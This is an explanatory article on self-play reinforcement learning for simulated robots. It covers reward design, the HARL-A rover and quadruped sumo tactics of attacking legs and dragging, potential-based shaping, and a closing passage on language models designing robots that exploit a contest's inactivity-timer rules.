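# Unintended strategies in self-play between robots: destabilising, dragging and other exploits of bodies, rules and physics

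## How robots are trained against each other

Self-play is a method of training robots against other robots that are also learning. Two robots, nearly always simulated, compete in a contest such as sumo wrestling. A training program adjusts the behaviour of one or both according to the result, and the robots compete again, often millions of times. Engineers use self-play to teach skills such as balancing, shoving and dodging without having to describe them beforehand. Because the training is based largely on results, the robots often find ways of winning that nobody intended. *HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated sumo contest in which wheeled rovers learned to attack the legs of four-legged robots, while the four-legged robots learned to drag rovers out of the ring.

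### A single match

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built a simulated sumo match in which two robots stand in a round arena and each has to knock the other down or push it out of the ring. They tried two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints and a humanoid with seventeen. Morphology is the technical word for a robot's body, meaning its shape, mass, joints, and wheels or legs.

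At every time step, a small fraction of a second, each robot receives measurements of its own joint angles and speeds, the forces where something touches its body, the opponent's position and joint angles, both robots' distances from the edge, and the time remaining. The robot's policy is the learned rule that turns these measurements into motor commands. In the policies described here, a neural network gives the middle of a bell curve for each motor, and the program draws the actual command at random from that curve. The same situation therefore leads to slightly different movements each time, and some of them work better than others.

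One match, from the starting positions to a win, a loss or the end of the allotted time, is an episode. A reward is a number that the program assigns to a robot during or after the episode. In this sumo task the winner receives +1000 and the loser −1000, and after a draw both receive −1000. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error procedure that changes the policy so as to increase the total reward over an episode:

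total = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᵀ·r_T

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor, which Bansal and colleagues set at 0.995. The discount makes later rewards count for less. At the start of a match, a win 500 steps away is worth about 82 points instead of 1000, so the training favours quick wins. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a late defeat, so a robot that is going to lose does better by holding out.

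The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, runs a large batch of matches in parallel (409,600 time steps per round in this experiment). It compares the results with an estimate of what usually follows from the same position, and makes movements that led to better results than expected more probable. It also limits how far the policy can shift in one round, so that a few lucky matches do not change it drastically. The procedure makes a movement more frequent if wins tend to follow it, without any description of what a good or fair throw is.

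### Outcome rewards and shaping rewards

The +1000 for a win is an outcome reward, which depends only on the result of the match. Such a reward is almost useless early in training. A humanoid that cannot yet stand will practically never win by moving its joints at random, and without an occasional win the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra points for intermediate behaviour that makes learning easier. In the sumo task, Bansal and colleagues gave a bonus for staying upright and subtracted points for effort, hard impacts and distance from the centre of the ring.

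The researchers then phased out the shaping reward. If s is the shaping reward at a given step and W is the result of the match, a robot received α·s at every step before the last and α·s + (1 − α)·W at the last step. α fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds, roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training. To test whether phasing out the reward mattered, the researchers trained other robots that kept it throughout, then matched the two groups in simulation, 800 games at a time. The robots trained with the phased-out reward won by a wide margin. In the sumo ring, the robots that kept the shaping reward had learned to stand and move towards the centre, the behaviour it encouraged.

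*X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trains humanoid robots to box, separates the two kinds of reward in another way. Each new policy learns in simulation from a shaped reward, but the researchers compare policies only by the result of a bout: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This scoring makes the bout a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The sumo match of Bansal and colleagues is not quite zero-sum, because both robots lose 1000 points for a draw.

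A reward that is easy to measure can differ from what the designer wanted. Behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose is called specification gaming. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a standard example from the video game CoastRunners, in which a boat that was rewarded for scoring points circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

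Google DeepMind (2020) classifies the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. "Potential-based" shaping avoids this fault. The designer assigns each situation a single value and bases the shaping reward only on changes in that value, so a robot that circles back to where it started earns no net shaping reward, ignoring discounting.

### Learning opponents

A designer could also program the opponent by hand, for example to walk straight ahead and push. But its skill would be fixed, so a beginner might never beat it, and a robot that beat it every time would have little left to learn. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a plain-language account of the same sumo experiments, adds that designing tasks to produce each skill takes effort and ingenuity, and that the resulting behaviour can be no more complex than the tasks people think of. An opponent that learns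 at the same pace is about the right difficulty at every stage. Bansal and colleagues call this a natural curriculum, where a curriculum is a sequence of training stages from simple skills to the full contest.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-play" in the narrow sense, in which a policy plays against copies or past versions of itself. When the bodies or tasks differ, as with a rover and a legged robot, each side has its own policy and the two train as rivals. This is usually called self-play too.

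The simplest scheme pits the newest policies against each other and updates both at once. Early in training, one side can pull ahead and the other never recover, as Bansal and colleagues found in a simulated race between two ants. Another scheme alternates between the two sides, freezing one policy while the other learns for a set number of steps. Peterson and colleagues call this "leapfrog" training and find that it generally gives stable learning curves, though in their simulations simultaneous updating also produced usable policies. Their software can also freeze one side permanently, which gives the other a fixed opponent and is mainly useful for comparison.

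If the contest resembles rock-paper-scissors, training under any of these schemes can cycle without making progress, because a policy that has learned to beat its current opponent may forget how to beat an older one. The usual remedy is to draw the opponent for each match from a pool of past versions, so that a policy has to keep beating its rivals' old strategies as well as their latest.

Which earlier versions of an opponent a robot should train against depends on its body. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated sumo robots against different pools of these versions, then had the resulting robots fight each other. Ants did best when they had trained against versions from the whole history, winning an average of 50 percent of their matches, compared with 34 percent for ants trained against only the latest version. Humanoids did best with the more recent half of the history, winning 63 percent,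 compared with 25 percent for those trained against only the latest version. The researchers suspect that even a beginner ant is a challenge because it moves around randomly in a small arena, whereas a beginner humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing.

Drawing evenly from the pool wastes matches on opponents that the policy already beats. Zhang and colleagues describe a prioritised version in which the chance of drawing an opponent grows with the difficulty of beating it, for instance in proportion to (1 − x)², where x is the policy's win rate against that opponent. An opponent it beats 20 percent of the time is then drawn 64 times as often as one it beats 90 percent of the time. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes another kind of scheme, in which several policies learn in parallel and the program drops the weak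 ones and adds altered versions of the rest.

Liu and colleagues trained humanoid robots to box using a pool of policies. Their program plays these policies against each other across different humanoid bodies, records the results in a table, and uses the table to calculate how often to draw each opponent. It then trains a new policy against frozen opponents drawn in those proportions, adds it to the pool and repeats the process. The policy chooses from 17 commands, such as a left hook or a dodge, and a second network turns the command into joint movements. This gives it less room to find new ways to win than a policy that controls every motor directly. After training the system in simulation, the researchers ran it on two physical humanoids, the A3 and the G1, which boxed without falling.

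### What the simulator computes

Even the boxers learned their strategy in simulation. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025), a report on the company's simulator for training robots, explains that data from physical robots are slow and expensive to collect, and that events such as high-speed collisions endanger equipment and people. A fight consists largely of such events. A simulator can also run thousands of copies of the same match at once on a graphics processor, which has cut training times for complex robot tasks from days to hours. Peterson and colleagues trained for 10¹⁰ steps, which would take one pair of physical robots more than six years of uninterrupted fighting at 50 steps per second.

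The simulator advances the world in small time steps and does much the same work at each. It begins with the motors. A common arrangement lets the policy name a target angle for a joint, and a simple controller converts the target into a turning force:

force = stiffness × (target angle − current angle) − damping × joint speed

*Isaac Lab* can add limits on force and speed, friction inside the joint and delays in communication, because real motors have all of these.

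The simulator then looks for shapes that touch or nearly touch. A scene with 30 shapes has 435 possible pairs, so MuJoCo, the simulator that Bansal and colleagues used, rules out most of them with quick tests before checking the rest in detail. For each contact it finds, it calculates a force that pushes the two bodies apart and a friction force along the surface. The maximum friction is proportional to how hard the surfaces press together, so a simulated robot loses grip when its weight comes partly off its wheels or feet, as a real one would.

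The forces then go into the equation of motion, which in MuJoCo's *Computation*, the manual chapter on the underlying mathematics, has the form

M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

The simulator solves for a, the acceleration of every joint and body, then moves everything forward by one time step and repeats. M describes the masses and how they are distributed, c combines gravity with the forces that arise from the motion itself, τ is mainly the motor forces from the first step, and f is the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into their effect on the joints. M and J depend on the robot's body, so the same shove can topple one robot and barely move another.

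Contact forces are the hard part of the calculation, and the MuJoCo manual describes both its own method and the main alternative as approximations to physical reality. For instance, MuJoCo lets bodies sink into each other slightly and assumes that a dented material has recovered its shape before the next touch. A policy trained in the simulator learns to win under these rules, even if real floors and legs behave differently.

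### Sims's virtual creatures

Contests between simulated bodies are older than the present algorithms. In 1994 Karl Sims, working with a supercomputer from Thinking Machines, let virtual creatures compete for a cube. Two creatures started on opposite sides of it and had eight seconds of simulated time. If d₁ and d₂ were their final distances from the cube, the first creature scored

1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

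and the second scored the remainder of 2. A creature that ended 1 unit from the cube with its opponent 3 units away thus scored 1.5. If it also shoved the opponent back to 9 units, it scored 1.8 without having come any closer itself. Keeping the other creature away was worth points, and Sims had intended that; the score left open how to do it.

Sims used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning, and evolved both the bodies and the networks that controlled them. In a typical population of 300, the best-scoring fifth survived each generation, and mutated or recombined copies of them replaced the rest. In most runs, two species faced each other, and every creature competed against the other species' best scorer from the previous generation, much as a policy today may train against its rival's latest version.

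Some creatures pushed the opponent away from the cube. Others covered the cube with their bodies to block the opponent, and one large creature nudged the cube aside and pinned its smaller rival down. Several two-armed creatures batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other, and the fastest of these was the overall winner when Sims matched the best creatures from many runs. In some runs the lead passed back and forth as one species evolved a counter to the other's method, while in others one species stayed ahead throughout.

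Sims foresaw that creatures could win easily by growing tall and falling onto the cube, so he made each one start behind a slanting plane that forced taller creatures to begin further back. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he points to a reel of outtakes in which the creatures had found other, unexpected ways to cheat.

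## The sumo experiment with rovers and four-legged robots

Peterson and colleagues at Utah State University kept their robots' bodies fixed and trained only the policies, whereas Sims let his creatures' bodies evolve along with their behaviour. They simulated two existing machines, a four-legged robot and a small wheeled rover, and gave each sumo team one of each. All the results come from simulation. The experiment is part of their work on HARL-A, their software framework for training different kinds of robots against each other. They published the paper in October 2025 and later revised it, and the two versions differ on how regularly the unplanned strategies appeared.

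### Two robots and their simulator

The quadruped is the ANYmal C, which ANYbotics builds for jobs such as inspection. The Oxford Robotics Institute, which uses one in its experiments, gives its weight as 50 kilograms. The rover is the Leatherback, an NVIDIA research platform for autonomous driving. According to NVIDIA's *Robot Assets*, a catalogue of the robot models in its simulator, the Leatherback's wheels have a radius of 9.95 centimetres and are 24 centimetres apart.

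Peterson and colleagues picked the ANYmal and the Leatherback because they differ so much. The ANYmal has to coordinate many joints, and its feet constantly make and break contact with the ground. The Leatherback is fast, and it is simple to control because its policy sets little beyond its wheel speeds. Unlike the ANYmal, it has no limbs to reach out with.

The matches run in IsaacLab, which adds reinforcement learning to NVIDIA's physics simulator (*NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, 2026). The same group had already used IsaacLab to train mixed teams of simulated robots on six cooperative tasks (Haight, Peterson and colleagues, *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Learning in Isaac Lab*, 2024). HARL-A adapts that framework for contests.

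With four robots in each match, the simulator's throughput stopped rising at around 5,000 simultaneous copies, whereas in single-robot training it kept rising beyond 10,000. Spread over 5,000 copies at 50 steps per second, the 10¹⁰ training steps come to about 11 hours of simulated fighting per copy.

### Learning to walk and push

The robots did not begin by fighting. Peterson and colleagues used a curriculum of three stages, and the quadruped spent the first of them learning to walk to a point. Its reward was

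reward = W + δ·(1 if the robot has reached the goal, otherwise 0) + γ·(1 − tanh(α·d))

W is a sum of shaping rewards for walking, d is the distance to the goal, and δ, γ and α are constants. (Here γ is a weight, not the discount factor.) Since tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, the last term equals γ at the goal, about 0.24γ where α·d is 1, and 0.04γ where α·d is 2. The robot therefore gains little from this term by moving closer when it is far from the goal, and much more over the last stretch.

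A rover can drive without such training, and it seems to have skipped this stage. The group's list of released policies includes a pretrained starting policy for the quadruped's next task but not for the rover's.

In the next stage, each robot learned to push a block out of the ring, with no opponent present. The reward was

reward = (r̂ + d̂)·Δt + T + δ·(P − Q)

P is 1 if the block has left the ring, and Q is 1 if the robot has left it. The term r̂ = tanh(r/r_max) grows as the block nears the boundary, so r is presumably the block's distance from the centre and r_max the radius of the ring. The term d̂ = 1 − tanh(d/r_max) grows as the robot nears the block. Δt is the length of a time step, and T is a small penalty at every step. Without that penalty, a robot could score quite well by holding the block just inside the line and collecting r̂ and d̂ until the episode ended.

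In this stage, the robots learned the intended way to win at sumo, which is to get behind something and push it out of the ring while staying inside. They got no practice in the strategies that appeared later, because a block has no legs to attack and a robot that can push it has little reason to drag it.

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, but a match requires information, such as the opponents' positions, that does not exist while a robot is learning to walk. To move a policy from one stage to the next, Peterson and colleagues gave the network all its inputs from the start and filled the unused ones with zeros, a method they call a zero buffer. On the project page, which still has the first version's title, *A Framework for Scalable Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Adversarial RL in IsaacLab*, they report that this slowed early learning slightly but made the transitions between stages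 smoother.

### The reward for a match

In the last stage, the block disappears and the two teams fight. If i is one team and j the other, team i receives

R_i = τ·(L_j − L_i − φ)·κ

L_i is 1 if any robot on team i has left the ring and 0 otherwise, and L_j is the same for team j. The term φ is 1 if time has run out and 0 otherwise. The factor τ is 0 if both teams lose a robot at the same moment, which wipes out the reward, and 1 in all other cases. κ is a constant that sets the size of the reward. A match can therefore end in four ways:

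| Result | Team i | Team j |
|---|---|---|
| A robot from team j leaves the ring | +κ | −κ |
| A robot from team i leaves the ring | −κ | +κ |
| Both teams lose a robot at the same moment | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | −κ | −κ |

This reward depends only on the outcome of the match. The shaping rewards for walking and pushing are gone, though the robots keep the habits they learned from them. The formula also has no term for falling over, so a toppled quadruped doesn't reduce its team's reward unless it crosses the line. In the sumo match of Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, a robot could win by knocking its opponent down.

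Peterson and colleagues describe the aim as pushing all opposing robots out of the arena, but in their formula L_j becomes 1 as soon as any one opponent leaves. A team can therefore win by targeting whichever opponent is easier to remove.

### A separate critic for each team

The learning algorithm compares each result with an estimate from a second neural network, the critic, which learns to make these estimates during training. Haight and colleagues' cooperative framework used one critic for all the robots, which suits robots with a common goal. Peterson and colleagues argue that a shared critic fails when robots compete.

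The reason is a matter of averages. Suppose that team A wins 80 percent of matches from a certain position and team B wins the other 20 percent. Setting κ to 1 and ignoring the discount, A can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and B can expect −0.6. A shared critic has to give a single number V for both, and training moves V towards the value with the smallest squared error:

(V − 0.6)² + (V + 0.6)² = 2V² + 0.72

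This is smallest when V is 0. The same is true for any other pair of opposite numbers, so the critic's estimate drifts to 0 whether A is about to win or lose.

That ruins the learning, because the algorithm reinforces a movement in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which things turned out better than the critic's estimate. Over a single step,

advantage = reward + γ·V(next position) − V(current position)

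where γ is the discount factor again. No team receives a reward until the match is over. If V is 0 everywhere, the advantage is 0 at every step before the last, including the step at which a rover first catches an opponent's leg. Algorithms of this type usually look several steps ahead, so a little credit for the final result would still reach the movements just before it, but it would fade quickly further back.

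With a critic for each team, A's estimate in the example is 0.6 and B's is −0.6. A movement that raises A's chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent raises A's estimate to 0.8, so the movement has an advantage of about 0.2. The algorithm then makes that movement more frequent, long before any robot has left the ring.

The cancellation is not quite complete in HARL-A, because both teams lose κ when time runs out. If this happens with probability p, a shared critic would settle at −p·κ. It could learn how likely a match was to time out, but not which team was ahead.

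*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) had already proposed a separate critic for each agent, so that agents could have different or opposed rewards. HARL-A needs only one critic per team, because the rover and the quadruped on a team share their reward.

The policies learn by HAPPO, a relative of Proximal Policy Optimization for groups of unlike agents. HAPPO updates the teammates one after another, and each update accounts for the changes already made to the others. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) justifies updating them in sequence with a proof that the advantage of a joint action equals the sum of individual advantages, each calculated given the preceding teammates' actions. The proof holds for cooperative games, including those where a team faces a frozen opponent, because the opponent is then part of the environment. It does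 not apply when both teams learn at once, as they did in some of the group's training, so whether the method works in that case has to be tested by experiment.

The case for separate critics also rests more on mathematics than on testing. The revised paper does not compare robots trained with shared and separate critics. The group released shared-critic variants of the sumo task so that others could make the comparison, but it lists only starting policies for these variants, so anyone who wants the comparison has to do the training.

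### Pulling legs and dragging rovers

The rovers learned in training to attack the legs of the opposing quadruped. Peterson and colleagues first described the rover as pulling one of the ANYmal's legs out from under it, and in the revision they describe it as targeting the legs. In both versions, this makes the quadruped lose its balance. The researchers attribute the tactic to low ground clearance, apparently the rover's, which would let it drive in among the legs.

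The quadrupeds learned to hook a rover with their limbs and drag it out of the ring. Training had rewarded them for using their legs to walk and to push a block, but they discovered on their own how to use a leg as an arm.

Neither the captions nor the text of the project page explains how the quadruped drags a rover out of the ring without leaving the ring itself. If it walks backwards over the line with the rover in tow, it crosses first and loses. If the two cross together, they tie and the match reward is zero. The quadruped would have to stand near the edge and swing the rover past its own body, or let go at the right moment. It could also put a leg well over the line without penalty if the program checks only the centre of its body, but the revised paper does not define the boundary test.

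Each team has one rover and one quadruped, so opponents can meet in four pairings, two of which match a rover against a quadruped. Peterson and colleagues describe tactics only for those two pairings, not for rover against rover or quadruped against quadruped.

The researchers stress that nobody assigned these roles. The only signal in the last stage was a team reward, identical for both robots on a team, so it did not specifically reward the rover for attacking legs or the quadruped for dragging. They conclude that a difference in bodies is enough by itself to produce a division of labour. The experiment does not fully support this, because the quadruped had been through a walking stage that the rover apparently skipped, so their training differed too. One check would be to see whether roles also appear in teams of identical robots. HARL-A includes such teams, but the revised paper does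 not compare their behaviour with that of the mixed ones. The difference in bodies is still the most likely explanation for the particular tactics, because a rover has no limbs to drag with.

In the other two HARL-A games, the behaviour that Peterson and colleagues describe is less odd and more or less what the rewards were meant to encourage. In soccer, one ANYmal plays against one Leatherback, and the rover either keeps the ball and scores or loses possession and concedes a goal. In 3D Galaga, small tanks try to keep a simulated laser beam within about one degree of a drone as it flies between waypoints.

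### Measuring improvement

To find out whether the robots were improving, Peterson and colleagues saved the policies at intervals during training. They ran each saved policy in 1,000 parallel matches against the initial policy and averaged the win rate. They tested robots trained against learning opponents and robots trained against a fixed one. In the revised paper, they report that win rates rose over training in all three games and that both groups had learned to exploit weaknesses in the initial policy.

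With a thousand matches, chance alone would rarely shift the measured win rate by more than about three percentage points. The choice of opponent is the weaker part of the design. The researchers preferred an unchanging opponent to one that was also learning because it gives a consistent baseline, but this opponent is a beginner. A policy can get better at beating a beginner while making no progress, or even getting worse, against skilled opponents. The win rate also counts all victories equally, whether by ordinary pushing or by dragging, so the curves don't show how often the robots used either of the unplanned tactics.

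The first version of the paper reports that trained Leatherbacks facing untrained ANYmals were an exception to the general improvement, even though this is the pairing in which attacking the legs should help. One possible reason is that after bringing a quadruped down, the rover still has to move a 50-kilogram machine over the line before time runs out, and an opponent that has collapsed in the middle of the ring may be harder to shift than one that is still walking. Whatever the cause, the exception is a reason not to assume that the rovers attacked legs because it worked especially well. A tactic can become common in training merely because it was a little better than what the rover did before.

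This exception does not appear in the revision. Peterson and colleagues say on the project page that trained policies consistently outperform their initial versions across the environments.

### How regularly the behaviours appeared

More importantly, the two versions differ on how consistently the behaviours appeared. In the first, Peterson and colleagues wrote that how common the behaviours were depended on the random initialisation, meaning the random numbers that fill the neural network before training. Different starting numbers can lead two runs with identical settings to different habits. In the revision, they wrote in the caption to the pictures of the two tactics that these "emerged consistently from morphological asymmetry".

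The statements can be reconciled. Every run may have produced some leg attacks and some dragging, but in very different amounts. The group may also have done further runs between the two versions and found the behaviours more regular than it first thought. But neither version appears to report the share of runs or wins in which each behaviour occurred, so "consistently" is hard to interpret. The earlier, more cautious wording is safer to rely on, and it also fits what one would expect from the method. The zero buffer leaves the inputs for the opponents blank during the walking stage, and training can hardly adjust the weights attached to a blank input. Those weights may still be close to their random starting values when the robot first meets an opponent. Its first clumsy reactions, which determine what it goes on to practise, would then depend partly on luck.

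It would not be difficult to train the same teams from, say, twenty different random starts, play a few hundred matches with the policies from each run, and count the different ways losing robots leave the ring. The group has released a trained policy for one of the mixed sumo variants, so others could start with that, although testing only that policy would not reveal how much the runs vary.

The experiment also lacks tests against unfamiliar opponents. Peterson and colleagues would like to see three: cross-play, in which policies from separate training runs meet each other; robustness to new kinds of opponent; and exploitability, which measures how far a policy's result against its worst-case opponent falls below the value it could guarantee itself. All three matter for the unplanned tactics because the rovers learned to attack the legs of quadrupeds that were learning alongside them, and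 those quadrupeds may have shared some peculiarity, such as a narrow stance, that made the attack easy. A quadruped from another run might step over the rover.

The group has also not reported any trials on hardware, though both robots exist outside the simulator. Peterson and colleagues call moving from simulation to real machines an open challenge for competitive tasks. Both tactics depend heavily on contact forces, which are difficult to simulate.

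## How the rules of a match reward unplanned ways of winning

The match reward in the sumo experiment depends only on the result, so a rover earns its team the same reward whether it just shoves a quadruped over the line or disables one of the quadruped's legs first. The reward does not penalise gripping, tripping or blows that would wreck a real machine, so robots can use them even though the designers may have expected a shoving match.

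Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Scalable Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in IsaacLab*, the first version of the sumo paper, that designers have to balance frequent shaping rewards against rare rewards for success "to prevent unintended strategies". Their own final stage used only the reward for success.

### What an attack is worth

Whether a risky attack is worth trying depends on the reward a team gets for doing nothing. The following calculation is not in the paper by Peterson and colleagues, but it follows from their formula for the match reward. With the scaling constant κ set to 1, a team receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or a timeout, and 0 for a simultaneous exit.

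Suppose a team can either wait for the end of the match or make an attack that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. The attack is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

An attack that works one time in ten therefore has an expected reward of −0.8, which is better than the −1 for waiting. An attack that never works earns −1, the same as a timeout, so a team that would otherwise time out loses nothing by practising it. This matters most early in training, when a new tactic such as lunging at a leg will nearly always fail.

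Below the formula, however, the researchers write that ties and timeouts both give no reward, which contradicts the formula's −κ for a timeout. If a timeout gives 0, an attack is worth making only when 2p − 1 is greater than 0, meaning it wins more than half the time. The lunge that works one time in ten would then average 0.8 points less for the team than waiting, and training would discourage it.

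Peterson and colleagues outline the three training stages on the project page but give no timeout rule there, so it is unclear which rule the robots trained under. The released code should show this.

Discounting complicates the comparison, because waiting postpones the penalty as well as incurring it. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Bansal and colleagues used (the one in the rover experiment may differ), a timeout penalty 500 steps away is worth only −0.08 now. An attack that settles the match at once is better than waiting if it wins more often than this:

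| Steps left in the match | If a timeout pays −1 | If a timeout pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46% | 50% |
| 100 | 20% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |

A team facing the penalty should therefore be fairly careful at the start and try almost anything near the end, whereas the threshold stays at one half throughout if there is no penalty.

The penalty also means that the match, like that of Bansal and colleagues, is not quite zero-sum. Two teams that cannot move each other would both score higher by stepping over the line together, for 0 each. Such an agreement would be unstable, because a team that stays put while the other steps out gets +1.

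### Taking the opponent along

A robot that is about to go over the edge will receive a reward of −1. If it pulls an opponent over in the same time step, its team gets 0 instead. A last-moment grab that succeeds with probability q therefore raises the expected reward from −1 to q − 1, and trying it can't lower the reward because the match was already lost. A successful grab reduces the other team's reward from +1 to 0, so a robot on the winning side has a reason to push without being grabbed, for instance by giving a final shove and backing away.

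At 50 steps per second, a robot moving at one metre per second covers two centimetres in a step, so the two robots have to cross almost exactly together. But if the grab swings the opponent round and the opponent crosses even one step earlier, the robot that was losing wins outright.

The quadrupeds may have learned to drag rovers in steps. Hooking a leg over a rover would first have prevented a few losses, and pulling harder would later have won some matches. The reward rises at each step, which makes the tactic easier to learn than one that earns no reward until the robot can do it perfectly. But the published results do not show how the dragging began, and it could just as well have developed from clumsy pushing in the middle of the ring.

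### One robot is enough

A team needs to remove only one opponent to win, so an attack that works against just one of them can be worth learning. Suppose attacks on the opposing quadruped succeed 60 percent of the time, attacks on the rover succeed 30 percent of the time, and a failed attack loses the match. A team that ignores the rover can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If it had to remove both robots, and the attacks succeeded independently, it would win only 18 percent of the time and could expect 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 points.

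The rule therefore favours tactics that work against only one kind of body. A rover that has learned to attack legs does not need a way to beat other rovers. If a team had to remove every opponent from the ring, a tactic that works only on quadrupeds would get it halfway to a win.

The same rule means that each teammate adds risk. If two robots each have an independent 90 percent chance of staying in the ring, the chance that both stay in is 81 percent. A team could gain by keeping its weaker robot out of the fight, and that robot would still receive the full reward because teammates share it. Peterson and colleagues don't describe any robot hiding in this way, but their reward gives a vulnerable robot little reason to join the fight.

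### Why the robots may stop pushing

Training rewarded the robots for pushing before they met an opponent, but those rewards end when the matches begin. The robots still push at first, but the algorithm keeps this behaviour only as long as nothing else wins more often.

Even a small difference in win rate can change which strategy robots learn. Suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, and that pushing wins 55 percent of matches while attacking the legs wins 60 percent. Pushing then earns an average of 0.1 points per match and attacking the legs earns 0.2, so training gradually moves towards the legs. If pushing still earned a shaping reward of 0.3 points per match, its average would be 0.4, and the leg attack would have to win 70 percent of matches to equal it.

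Keeping the shaping reward would have protected the intended style of fighting but led to fewer wins. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the robots that kept this reward lost heavily.

Pushing probably did not vanish altogether, in any case, because a rover still has to get a toppled quadruped over the line.

### Shaping rewards that do not change the best policy

Potential-based shaping cannot make a worse policy look better. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out its form. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward whenever the robot goes from situation s to situation s′:

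F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If a match passes through the situations s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last situations cancel, because the robot gains each one when it enters a situation and loses it, equally discounted, when it leaves. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever a match can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting position. Every policy gets the same total from the shaping, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

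If the potential Φ is not 0 at the end of a match, there is a small loophole. Suppose Φ measures how close the opponent is to the edge, and the program does not reset it to 0 when time runs out. A robot would then earn points for having the opponent near the edge at that moment, even if it never pushed the opponent out.

Ng and colleagues also proved that adding a reward that is not potential-based may change which policy is best, unless more is known about the task. They traced some well-known faults in shaping to such rewards, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

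The shaping reward in the block stage of the sumo training is not potential-based, because it rewards the robot at each step for where it and the block are. It could be made potential-based by using the same two distance terms as the potential. Suppose the robot has brought the block up to the line, so that the two terms add up to 1.7. Under the published reward, the robot keeps receiving these terms while it holds the block there. Under the rewritten version with γ = 0.995, it would have received its reward on the way and would then lose 0.0085 at every step it waited.

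Potential-based shaping would not have stopped the leg attacks. The theorem says that shaping preserves whatever policy is best under the original reward, which in this match is for getting an opponent over the line. If attacking a leg is the best way to do that, it remains the best way after shaping. The method keeps a designer's badly chosen hints from changing which policy is best, but it does not add missing rules, such as a ban on attacking legs.

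The 1999 proof also assumes a single learner in an environment whose behaviour stays the same. In self-play, the best policy depends on the opponent, which keeps changing. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the proofs to several learners, showing that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are combinations of policies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The cancelling sum again shifts a player's total by the same amount whatever policy that player chooses, so shaping doesn't change how much a player would gain or lose by switching.

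Designers often want to change the shaping during training, for instance to phase it out. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko study potentials that vary over time. The shaping terms still cancel as long as the potential a robot gains on entering a situation equals the potential it loses on leaving.

But a contest can have several equilibria, and the guarantee does not determine which one the robots reach. According to *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, the shaping changes only how a learner explores. The study tested this method in KeepAway, a simulated soccer exercise, by encouraging players to keep their distance from teammates or to take on particular roles. In sumo, a potential that rises as the opponent nears the edge might lead the robots to practise pushing for longer, and they might settle into it before any of them discovered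 tactics involving the legs. That would depend on luck and timing, so a designer could not rely on it.

### Robots designed around the rules

In self-play, it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of an opponent that keeps learning. *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) provides a case with rules but no learning opponent. The researchers gave 21 language models the rules of a simulated robot fight and asked each to design a body and a control program.

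A language model designs these robots rather than training them through self-play. It writes the control program as ordinary code, which does not change between matches. In the simplest of the three procedures, the model produces ten designs with no feedback. In another, it revises a design over ten rounds, using data from simulated matches. In the third, it has a small workspace with the simulator, where it can test a robot against its own earlier designs. All the fights take place in MuJoCo, and nobody has built the robots.

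Two robots start on a raised round platform 15 metres across, and a robot that touches the floor below loses. If neither has lost after 300 seconds, the match is a draw, which counts as half a win in the rankings. Playing for a draw is therefore better than any attack that wins less than half the time. The same is true in sumo if a timeout gives a reward of 0. A weak robot could survive by sitting still or running away.

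Under the inactivity rule, a robot loses if its centre of mass has not been in two places at least half a metre apart during the previous ten seconds. The program checks this 100 times a second, starting ten seconds into the match. If both robots break the rule at the same check, the one whose centre of mass is more than a centimetre higher wins; otherwise they tie. The control programs can read both robots' inactivity timers.

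Under these rules, a robot can win by pinning its opponent, because a robot that cannot move eventually loses for inactivity. The attacker is not moving either, so the robot that stopped later wins. If a robot has been still for six seconds when an attacker arrives and pins it, it has four seconds left and the attacker has about ten. The control program by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 holds a pin when the opponent's timer will run out first. If it let go to make a better attack, the opponent could move half a metre and reset its timer.

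Other programs use the timer without touching the opponent. One, written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, holds still if the opponent stopped first and retreats if the opponent moves. Another, written by Z.ai's GLM-5.3, patrols the centre of the platform when it faces a flying robot it cannot reach. Patrolling keeps the robot's own timer low while it waits for the flyer's timer to reach its limit.

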